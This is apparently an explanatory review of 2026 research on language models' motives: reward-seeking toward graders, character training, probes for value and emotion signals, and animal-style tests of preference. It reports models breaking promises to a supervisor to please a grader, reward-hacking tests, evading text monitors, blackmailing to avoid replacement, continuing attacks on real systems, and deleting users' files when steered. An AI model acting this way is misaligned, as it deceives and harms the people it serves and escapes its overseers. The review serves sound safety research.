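A model's written reasoning alone cannot establish its motive, since the model can mention a grader without acting on that thought, or act on it without saying so. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed what models had learned about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy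 on documents that swapped the two preferences.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to complete a programming task. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
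| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents had to contrast the grader with the leadership, because a model that read only about the grader might have followed the grader's preference on the assumption that the developers shared it. The late checkpoint usually did what the documents said the grader rewarded, even when they said the leadership wanted the opposite.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence grew during training, though the increase was small or uncertain in some sets. The outcomes of conflicts between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little. They also applied the method to two models that others had trained to hack programming tasks. For one choice of style, the average shift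 toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

The method resembles Christopher Adams's test for habits in rats, since both test whether behaviour changes when the reason for an action changes. Longer training made the rats less sensitive to this change but made o3 more sensitive. This may be because the rats repeated one action for one reward, while o3 trained on many tasks in which no single habit would have worked.

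These findings count against the strongest reading of Turner's argument, at least for these checkpoints. But they don't show that the models valued reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking includes agents that pursue reward as a means to something else, so the test cannot distinguish Mallen's fitness-seekers from schemers.

It is also unclear whether later safety training removes the motive. In one test that tempted models to falsify records, OpenAI found that reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9 per cent of responses in the late checkpoint to 2.7 per cent in the released o3, while misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The released model may have acquired better motives, or it may have learned not to write about oversight. On an impossible programming task, such reasoning fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent.

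Newer models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a report released with the model. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that suppressing an internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

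### What a written character achieves

Developers also try to shape motives directly by writing down the character they want. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own a model specification. In *character training*, a model learns from such a document through examples, texts about it, or rewards for following it.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether a character trained this way survives later training that rewards conflicting behaviour. They gave gpt-oss-20b a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer certain cheeses. The last two made it easy to check whether training had worked, because the original model had neither preference. After training, the models almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies.

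The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematical problems. After 60 training steps, the original model gave seriously harmful answers to 82 per cent of new requests of this kind, and the character-trained models did so for 60 per cent. After 120 steps, there was little difference between them. Continuing to reward the models for following the constitution on other prompts kept the figure to 65 per cent. A model whose character training had left out the rule against harm took about as long to change, so the rule doesn't explain the delay.

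Before 92 per cent of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34 per cent for the original model. In one case, a model argued that a home-made blade was only a small weapon. The pattern resembles Byrnes's description of people who avoid sympathy by persuading themselves that a sufferer is fine. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that opposing rewards may have contributed to recent security incidents, including one in which a Claude model kept attacking real computer systems after arguing that they were simulated.

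Character training did not prevent reward hacking on programming tasks either, and on one set of tasks automated monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' hacks. It had more effect on behaviour less like what had been rewarded. On written tasks with obvious loopholes, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful", the character-trained models cheated about half as often as the original model after both had learned to hack code. Earlier studies may have found that trained character survives later reinforcement learning because their rewards did not favour the opposite behaviour.

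Researchers disagree about whether a constitution should explain its rules. Chloe Li and colleagues found that explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules. Khursheed and colleagues later compared bare rules, rules justified by the constitution's authority and rules justified by American interests, and found little difference. But the justifications they tested were unusual, and they used a single small model, trained only once on each version.

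## Reading value and emotion signals inside language models

The behavioural tests of o3 could not establish whether it valued reward for its own sake. Researchers can also look for motives inside a language model. They can record every number the network computes and change any of them while it runs, which no neuroscientist can do with a living brain.

### From reading a signal to changing it

A language model passes each fragment of text, or *token*, through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a *hidden state* for the token, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. To look for a signal, researchers collect hidden states from labelled texts, such as joyful and sad ones. They can then train a small program, called a *probe*, to predict the label from the hidden state, or subtract the average hidden state of the sad texts from that of the joyful ones to get a *direction*.

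Suppose hidden states had only three numbers, and the joyful texts averaged (4, 1, 2) and the sad ones (1, 1, 3). Subtracting the sad average from the joyful one gives the direction from sad to joyful, (3, 0, −1). To score a new text, researchers multiply its numbers by those of the direction and add the results. A text at (3, 2, 1) scores 8, and one at (1, 2, 3) scores 0. In *activation steering*, they add the direction to the hidden state while the model runs and see whether its behaviour changes. In *ablation*, they remove the direction from the hidden state. Scoring, steering and ablation correspond to recording from, stimulating and silencing neurons in a mouse.

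A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) tested both presence and use in two small Qwen models. Probes that received only eight emotion scores distinguished positive tweets from negative ones with about 90 per cent accuracy. But removing the emotion directions from the models reduced accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random directions that disturbed the hidden states equally. The comparison with random directions was needed because any large disturbance can damage a model.

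Even a signal that affects behaviour is easy to mislabel. If it rises when things seem good, it may represent the model's chance of success, the desirability of an outcome, or the emotion of the character whose words the model is writing. These can differ. For example, a robot can be almost certain to reach a charger it does not need, and a novelist can write a terrified character while the chapter is going well.

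### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

Suppose a model earns 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 otherwise. The value of a half-finished solution is then the probability that the model will finish it correctly. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes to estimate this value, using temporal-difference learning, the same method the warehouse robot used in its corridor. After they removed the least important inputs, the probes did about as well with fewer than 1 per cent of the numbers in the hidden state. Xu and colleagues call this small set *value neurons*.

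Before the model starts its answer, these neurons predict success only moderately well. Given one question the model would get right and one it would get wrong, the probes scored the first higher 67 per cent of the time, averaged over four models and two problem sets. Predicting from question length alone gave 62 per cent, and was more accurate than the probes in the smallest model. By the end of an answer, the probes were mostly above 80 per cent.

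Xu and colleagues then set 1 per cent of the neurons in a single layer to zero while a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved maths problems. Without interference, it solved 75.2 per cent:

| Layer | Accuracy without value neurons | Accuracy without random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |

Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 also reduced accuracy on two other reasoning tests, from 93.0 to 52.8 per cent and from 82.2 to 66.2 per cent. But accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed by less than 4 percentage points.

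Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and name two possible confounds. Probes trained on different sets of answers might pick out different neurons. Some of the chosen neurons may also be unusually active, and zeroing such neurons could disrupt a network whatever they represent. The fall to 1.2 per cent suggests that these neurons do something more general than signal value, because a model that had lost only its estimate of success should misjudge when to give up but still be able to do arithmetic. Performance on factual questions may have held up because the answers are short, which gives errors less chance to accumulate.

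To look for prediction errors, Xu and colleagues divided solutions into paragraphs. After each paragraph, they had the model finish the solution several times and used the share of correct answers as the current value. If 3 in 10 completions are correct before a paragraph and 8 in 10 after it, the prediction error is 0.5, ignoring discounting. A small share of neurons again carried most of the information. One neuron's activity peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a logical mistake.

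These *dopamine neurons* may partly be value neurons. Xu and colleagues kept only paragraphs that changed the value by more than 0.3. Because a value always lies between 0 and 1, one of these paragraphs that ends with a value above 0.7 must have raised it, and one that ends below 0.3 must have lowered it. A probe that read only the current value could therefore tell many rises from falls.

Either way, the signal can help models solve problems. Three models solved an average of 72.3 per cent of problems when they wrote four versions of each next paragraph and kept the one with the highest predicted error. They solved 66.1 per cent when the version was chosen at random, and 67.3 per cent when it was chosen by asking the model how likely each version was to be right.

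### The value axis

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for an internal signal of being on the right track that is not specific to maths. They derived it from a guessing game in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 after each attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 of these games, which let the researchers control when the player discovered the rule.

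A player who has discovered that a dash earns +1 might write, "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." After writing the dash, the player can expect the reward. Jiang and colleagues fed the games to Qwen3-8B, then took its average hidden state after the rule was met and subtracted its average from before. They used 50 rules, from punctuation marks to names of birds, so that no single rule would dominate. This difference, the *value axis*, also separated text before the rule was met from text after it for 25 new rules. However, words that follow the dash always come later in the paragraph, so the axis could partly reflect position. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have picked up irrelevant components.

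The axis also worked in tasks unlike the game. On competition maths problems, activity along it dropped sharply just before the model wrote "Wait" or a similar phrase and changed its approach. Steering upwards made the model backtrack less and say more often that an unfinished solution would turn out correct. The model also said yes less often when asked whether the solution would be incorrect, so the steering had not simply made it agreeable. In programming, upward steering gave shorter code with fewer comments, and downward steering gave long, rambling explanations. An engineer could use the axis to make an agent more persistent, but the agent would also persist with a wrong approach.

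Preference training changed the values read from the axis, although it did not target them. Jiang and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train 50 copies of the model, each to favour one word, such as "accordion", over the others in a list. After training, the copies chose their word 88 per cent of the time, up from 27 per cent. The share of trials in which that word had the highest value of all the options rose from 21 per cent, about chance level, to 36.2 per cent. The training also affected how the copies wrote programs. Copies that had to use their favoured word to name things in a program wrote fewer comments, while copies trained to avoid a word wrote more comments when they had to use it.

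Jiang and colleagues interpret the value axis as the assistant's confidence in what it is doing. Two further tests count against reading it as a measure of how much the model likes a word. The favoured word gained value when it appeared in the model's own answer, but hardly at all when it appeared in the user's list of options. Steering an option upwards along the value axis in that list did not make the model choose it more often. Steering along a different direction, the *boundary axis*, raised the rate at which the model chose the option from 37.7 to 44.1 per cent. The researchers built the boundary axis by comparing the paragraph in which the player discovered the rule with the next one, written after the first +1. They interpret it as a general notion of how good something is.

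In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Andy Han, David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov found a related direction by training models in a maze whose symbols had no emotional associations, then comparing hidden states on rewarded and punished paths. Steering with the punishment pattern in unrelated tasks produced gloomy self-reports, uncertainty, refusals and excessive backtracking. It did so even in models that had not been trained on the maze, so reinforcement learning seems to have used a good-or-bad signal that the models already had.

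### Preferences that change with the character

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used models' choices to look for a signal for desirability. They offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and recorded which one each model carried out. They used these choices to score every task, then trained a probe to predict the scores from hidden states. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. The predictions were almost as good on subjects left out of training.

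The probe's weights form a *preference vector*. When Gilg and colleagues added this vector to one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's, Gemma chose the first task 99 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent when they reversed the signs. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

They next asked Gemma to play an evil character. They took 500 harmful requests, wrote a harmless version of each, and gave the model replies that carried them out. The table shows the average score of the harmful versions minus that of the harmless ones. The last column comes from a separate program that encodes what a text is about, with a probe trained on the same preferences:

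| Character | Gemma's preference vector | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Usual assistant | −4.52 | −3.23 |
| Evil character | +1.15 | −1.01 |

The sign flipped inside Gemma but not in the text encoder, so the wording of the conversation alone probably does not explain the change. This control is not decisive, because the sign did flip in the text encoder in another test, where the prompt told the model to lie. True statements also scored higher than false ones on the preference vector, so it may represent whatever the current character endorses rather than preference alone.

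A vector trained only on the usual assistant also worked on other characters. Across six of them, steering with it moved the chance of choosing a task from about 5 to about 95 per cent. When the model wrote freely, steering made the evil character more evil but did not make the usual assistant evil. The evil character's preferences had a slight negative correlation with the assistant's (−0.15), but a positive one with the predictions of the probe trained on the assistant (0.24). A probe that only repeated the assistant's preferences would have done worse, but this one still accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation.

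These findings may not hold for every model. In Qwen, the preference vector predicted choices, but steering with it had no comparable effect. Gilg and colleagues also compared the usual assistant with a version of Qwen that had become sadistic through training rather than a prompt. A probe trained on either one could predict almost nothing about the other's preferences. They suggest that larger models may keep different characters' preferences more separate. A probe tested on the usual assistant could therefore fail when training has changed the model's character.

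### Emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, from "blissful" to "vengeful". In each story, a character felt the emotion, but the text didn't name it. To get each *emotion vector*, the researchers averaged the hidden states for that emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed patterns common in neutral conversations.

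These vectors respond to meaning rather than individual words. When a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol, the "terrified" vector was more active for 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000, although the two messages differed by only one digit. The main way the vectors differ from one another also correlates with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, at 0.81. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two small open models, so this pattern is not unique to Claude.

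To connect emotions with preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between every pair of 64 activities, then ranked the activities with Elo scores, as used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Formatting a table is easy but scored far below being trusted, so the ranking does not follow the chance of success. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high, and those that activated "hostile" tended to score low.

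The researchers then steered half of the activities and left the others alone. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, an activity that had won half its comparisons would win about 77 per cent with "blissful" steering and about 15 per cent with "hostile" steering. Across 35 vectors, those most closely associated with preference also had the largest effects on it.

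### Blackmail and cheating

In one test, Claude plays a company's email assistant. It learns that a new system will soon replace it and that the manager in charge is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final one recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. They steered with a strength of 5 per cent of the hidden state's usual size:

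| Steering | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Away from "desperate" or towards "calm" | 0% |

They also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when they strongly suppressed the "desperate" signal and about 70 per cent when they strongly increased it. The difference overstates how much desperation adds to normal behaviour, because both figures come from steered models. Without steering, the model cheated 30 per cent of the time on one of the tasks.

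Steering the model towards "desperate" on that task left no visible emotion in the text. The model simply described a formula that would pass the tests. Steering it away from "calm" produced capital letters and open talk of cheating. A monitor that reads only the text could therefore miss the steering towards "desperate".

The blackmail results did not follow a single scale from bad to good emotions. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, while suppressing "nervous" made it more common, apparently because the model had fewer moral doubts. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more likely to flatter users, and steering away from them made it harsher.

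Steering can push a model into states that it would rarely reach on its own. Without steering, "desperate" was more active in the versions of the blackmail scenario that led to more blackmail, but there were only six versions. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, review the wider evidence and conclude that natural states are weaker and less consistent than steered ones. In one study they cite, steering along a "pain" direction raised harmful choices from at most 4 per cent to between 25 and 75 per cent, but situations that naturally activated the same direction never led to a harmful choice. In their own experiment, Gemma 3 27B read an answer key 38 percentage points more often after users rejected its answers, which suggests that ordinary events can matter too.

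### The search for a lasting mood

Claude's emotion vectors mostly follow the emotion relevant to the words it is about to write, whereas a person who has received terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. When a frantic user writes to a calm assistant, the "calm" vector is inactive during the user's message and active during the reply. The model uses nearly the same vectors for any character who is speaking and a separate set for the other party. Sofroniew and colleagues found no vectors reserved for the assistant.

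Researchers also searched directly for a lasting emotional state in the model. They wrote dialogues in which a character had one of 15 emotions but either hid it, discussed something neutral or talked about other people. A probe identified the emotion 39 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7 per cent by chance. But it responded weakly to ordinary documents, and the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the invented dialogues.

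The method may have missed a lasting state, but a language model may not need one. A mechanism called *attention* lets the model use earlier text each time it writes a new token, so it can infer again that the assistant has been failing for an hour. If its mood is only recomputed from the text in this way, deleting the record of the failures should remove the mood.

Training can still give a model lasting response tendencies. After post-training, vectors such as "brooding" and "reflective" were more active in Claude than in the original text predictor, and "playful" and "enthusiastic" were less active. To separate such tendencies from the effects of the conversation, Jhaveri and colleagues propose giving a retrained model and its original the same conversation history. When they tested a version of Gemma they had trained to be less frustrated, it still showed less frustration and broke fewer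 rules than the original.

### How far the comparison with animals holds

The signal most resembles dopamine in what it tracks, which in both cases seems to be whether things are going better or worse than expected. Artificial bursts of dopamine also make rats learn, but Xu and colleagues did not show that the model learns anything from its dopamine neurons. A finished model's connections stay fixed, so it could learn only within the conversation. A closer equivalent of the rat experiments would activate these neurons just after a poor step and test whether the model repeats that step in later problems in the same conversation.

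The flip in Gemma's preference vector resembles the result of the Dead Sea salt experiment, where the salt lever also took on the opposite value without new training. But the lever's value changed because of a sodium deficiency, which salt relieves. Gemma's vector flipped because of a character set by a prompt, and carrying out harmful tasks does not remove that character.

Emotion vectors influence choices similarly to animal emotions, but they lack the bodily responses. A frightened animal has a racing heart and stress hormones that take time to subside. The fear also belongs to the animal itself, whereas Claude's "afraid" vector can apply to the user, the assistant or a character in a story. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore use the term *functional emotions*, meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on human emotion, and do not claim that Claude feels anything.

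## Testing whether a language model's preferences move its behaviour

Gilg and colleagues showed that a preference vector can control which of two tasks Gemma picks. But an animal that wants something does more than pick it when offered a choice. A hungry rat also runs to food, presses levers for it and returns to where it found some. Researchers have adapted tests from the study of animals to learn whether a language model's preferences affect its behaviour in similar ways.

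### How researchers infer motivation in animals

Animals cannot say what they want, so experimenters measure how hard they will work to get it. If each food pellet requires more and more lever presses, the animal eventually stops pressing. A *demand curve* plots how much food the animal obtains against the number of presses required per pellet, and so measures how strongly it wants the food. Experimenters can also test one motive against another. In 2009, Mirjam Appel and Robert Elwood gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells and found that the crabs were less ready to abandon shells from a species they preferred.

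Another test, *conditioned place preference*, measures whether an animal returns to where it received a drug. The animal receives the drug in one compartment and nothing in another. Later, without the drug, it chooses where to spend its time.

The last test is whether the animal acts to end a state. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) cites evidence that animals in pain may choose to consume painkillers, and that patients given a placebo ask for extra pain relief more often than patients given an effective drug. An animal that presses a lever for a painkiller might simply like pressing levers, so it is important to compare real relief with sham relief. If the animal wants relief, it should press less once the drug works.

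### Fitting utilities to choices

The easiest way to test a language model's preferences is to ask it to choose between two outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B". They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options to estimate how likely the model was to choose one outcome over the other.

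They then gave each outcome a *utility*, a number that is higher the more the model favours the outcome. Because a model's answers vary, they treated each utility as a bell curve with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, they divided the gap between the two means by the combined spread of the curves:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

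The probability of choosing $x$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, $z$ is 1 and the model should choose $x$ 84 per cent of the time. Raising both variances to 2 lowers $z$ to 0.5 and the predicted probability to 69 per cent. A program adjusts the means and variances to bring the predicted probabilities as close as possible to the observed ones.

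Utilities would fit a model's choices poorly if the choices formed cycles, with $x$ preferred to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. The utilities also predicted the choices of more capable models better, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge as models grow. Some results were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

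When they had no clear preference between two outcomes, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B", whichever outcome came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt forces a choice. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, which made the utilities fit better.

### The dispute over coherence

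A set of numbers that fits a model's choices on one list may not describe values that extend to new choices. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this by making outcomes better or worse. If a model prefers a modest gain in religious freedom to a new park, for example, it should still prefer the gain in freedom when that gain is larger.

One study built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of one outcome from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if its rate of choosing the ladder outcome never fell as that outcome improved. The 16 model configurations passed 59.5 per cent of comparisons on average, with a range from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent. The models could tell the better version from the worse, since they chose the better one about 97 per cent of the time when they compared two steps directly.

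Coherence did not rise steadily with size. With reasoning switched off, the scores were 25.3 per cent for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54.1 for Mini and 41.3 for the full model. Reasoning raised all three scores but lowered that of another model, GLM-4.5. Models were most coherent about saving lives and species and least coherent about religion and personal freedom, on which their training texts also contain conflicting views.

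This test is strict, because a single small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If each of the six steps had an independent 8 per cent chance of going the wrong way, a model would pass about 60 per cent of the time. The test can also be too lenient, because a model that doesn't respond to the changes at all never dips and so passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score but also an unusually flat average curve, so some of its passes may reflect a lack of response to the changes.

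The two studies' findings are therefore more compatible than their conclusions suggest. A model can have a rough ranking that predicts most of its choices and still make many local reversals. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a single ranking may also fit imperfectly because a model's choices come from several.

The answers a tester allows also affect the result. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that letting models answer that two actions were equal, or that the choice depended on circumstances, changed how well their stated preferences matched their choices in dilemmas. A tester who forces a choice between the two actions may record a preference where there is none.

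A model's choices in one setting also only partly predict its choices in another. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility just over 60 per cent of the time. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict the last round of several games, where planning ahead no longer matters. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would end up with.

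### Working for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do better work for outcomes they prefer, much as rats press a lever longer for bigger portions. They first ranked outcomes by each of seven models' preferences, using the method of Mazeika and colleagues. The outcomes were policies, or numbers of lives saved among particular animals, nationalities or religious groups. The utilities fitted to the models' choices predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back for testing.

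Each model then entered a writing competition in which, according to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The two versions of the prompt differed only in whether that outcome came from the top or bottom third of the model's own ranking. The models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Three language models judged each pair of entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

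The researchers ran other comparisons with the same tasks and judges:

| Entry | Compared with | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to make a strong effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The 95 per cent interval for the first row runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, so the data are consistent with at most a small advantage for preferred outcomes. No model showed a reliable advantage on any task. Larger differences in utility did not produce one, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote essays.

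The other rows rule out some simple explanations. The plea for effort improved the entries, so the models could write better and the judges could tell. It made the failure reports 66 words longer on average, while a preferred outcome added fewer than 2. The models also responded somewhat to what the sponsor would fund, since harmful causes made their work worse. They were not already doing their best work for low-ranked outcomes, because entries for high-ranked outcomes were no better than those written under the ordinary prompt, and the plea easily beat that prompt.

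The null result shows that a consistent ranking of outcomes is not enough to establish an incentive, but it does not rule out that models have incentives. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, or may have learned that the quality of their work should not depend on whose lives are at stake. Running the same experiment on people would help, because a person might consistently choose to save one group of strangers over another without writing a better essay for either. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the most advanced models, and preferences about a model's own situation, such as which task it gets next, might affect behaviour more than preferences about pandas.

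In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had already found a similar division. Models' preferences predicted which organisations they advised people to donate to and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

### Trading points for comfort

Other experiments resemble the one with hermit crabs. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) told models to win as many points as possible in a simple game. In some versions, the option with the most points came with a stated amount of pain, and in others, an option with fewer points came with pleasure.

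Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each made at least one trade-off in which they chose points until the stated pain or pleasure passed a threshold, then mostly switched to avoiding the pain or seeking the pleasure. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain however mild it was, but tended to choose points over pleasure.

The crabs received real shocks, whereas the models only read that an option would hurt. A model trained on human writing can work out that a person would give up a few points to avoid severe pain, and answer accordingly. The experiment therefore shows that models can weigh described pain against points, but not that any state inside them drives the decision.

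### Returning to a place

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, avoided this problem by changing the model's internal state without telling it. Their experiment resembles a place preference test. They used activation steering to add a pattern with positive or negative *valence*, which represents a state as good or bad. They derived this pattern from short passages about states such as contentment and dread.

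The model visited two "zones" six times each and described every visit in a few sentences. The zones had meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. The researchers steered the model only during visits to one zone, then switched the steering off and asked which zone it would like to continue in. Models tended to choose a zone linked to positive steering and avoid one linked to negative steering.

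The model's own words are an obvious explanation for this first result. Negative steering made the model describe a zone as terrifying, and that description was still in the conversation when it chose. Berg and Kaiser confirmed that the words alone could influence the choice.

They removed this influence by keeping the text fixed. As a language model reads a conversation, it stores intermediate results for each token and consults them when it writes later ones. Two conversations with exactly the same words can therefore leave different stored results. The fixed-text experiment used this fact in four steps:

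1. The model wrote all twelve descriptions without steering.
2. The researchers had it process the finished conversation again, adding the valence pattern only during the turns about one zone.
3. They switched the steering off and asked the model to choose.
4. They compared its choice with the one it made after processing the same words without any steering.

They measured the choice by the margin

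$$m = \log p_S - \log p_U$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of naming the steered zone and $p_U$ is the probability of naming the other. In one conversation, positive steering raised the margin from 1.78 to 3.53. If only the two zones count, the probability of choosing the steered one rose from 86 to 97 per cent, although every visible word was the same.

The effect grew with steering strength and was robust in five of seven models, but weak or inconsistent in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. Random patterns of equal strength had much smaller effects, as did meaningful patterns unrelated to valence, such as one for size. When the researchers asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed in every model that had shown it, so steering had not simply made the models more likely to say the zone's name whatever the question. Most models could still repeat their earlier descriptions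 accurately, which suggests that steering had not changed what they remembered of the text.

Berg and Kaiser also tested saved versions of one model, OLMo-2-32B, from different stages of training. The effect was nearly absent in the base model, which had only learned to predict text. It was small after the model had learned from example conversations and emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation. The valence pattern hardly changed between stages. Later training therefore seems to have connected an existing representation of good and bad to the model's choices.

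The models seem to have stored valence as a property of the zone rather than as a memory of their own state. Steering the descriptions of visits by a woman called Maya changed a model's own choice of zone about as much as steering the descriptions of its own visits did. It also changed the model's prediction of where Sam, who had never been to either zone, would go. An animal's place preference is usually evidence of how the animal felt in that place, but the models' choices do not support that reading.

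### Ending a state

In their last experiment, Berg and Kaiser let OLMo-2-32B control the steering. The model first wrote a few replies under an unexplained "adjustment", then received one tool that applied the adjustment to its next reply and another that removed it. From the second of eight rounds, the researchers imposed the adjustment by default. The table gives the share of steered turns on which the model removed it:

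| Adjustment | Removed |
|---|---|
| Strong negative steering | 35% |
| Half-strength negative steering | 21% |
| Random pattern | about 7% |
| Positive steering | 4–5% |

In one conversation, the model removed the negative steering in the same reply in which it denied having personal experiences. But it showed no clear sign of seeking positive steering, which would have suggested wireheading. It applied the strong positive adjustment to itself in 13.5 per cent of conversations, compared with 10 per cent when it had experienced no steering beforehand, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

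The removal experiment did not hold the text fixed. Training to give useful answers might have led the model to reset itself in response to gloomy or odd text in its recent replies, as it might correct a spelling mistake. The result also comes from a single model.

Tagliabue and colleagues found another reason for caution when they steered Qwen 2.5 models with a pattern for pain. The steered models pressed buttons that offered relief but deleted a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51 to 94 per cent of trials, compared with at most 5 per cent without steering. They also pressed when the button offered them nothing, so the presses may not have been attempts to get relief. When the 32-billion-parameter model had to choose between a harmful deletion and a harmless one, it chose the harmful one 94 per cent of the time.

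A model seeking only relief would have no reason to prefer the harmful button. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the steering mostly disrupted the models' usual avoidance of harm. The paper's earlier title said that models "act to relieve" harm, but the October 2026 version says only that they act on it.

### How these results fit together

Preferences clearly affected what a model selected, such as an outcome, a charity to recommend, a zone or a tool, but had little or no effect on how well it wrote. A rat's hunger, by contrast, affects both which lever it chooses and how long it keeps pressing.

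Training may explain the difference. Preference optimisation teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, so representing something as good can make the model more likely to name it. In the writing competition, the promised outcome depended on the whole essay, so it did not make one sentence look better than another. To be motivated by the outcome, the model would have had to connect better sentences with winning, and winning with the outcome. Training probably never rewarded that connection, but it often rewards following instructions and not helping with harmful projects. This would explain why the plea for effort and the harmful causes changed the models' work.

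This explanation is untested, and reasoning did not improve the essays, which counts somewhat against it, since a model that reasons could have made the connection explicitly. Another possible explanation is that Zhou and Ackerman's seven models were different from the ones Berg and Kaiser steered. A ranking of distant outcomes in the world also differs from a pattern inside the model. Running every test on one model, with one set of preferences, would help separate these explanations.

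### A testing protocol

A tester who wants to know whether a model's preferences motivate it could proceed as follows:

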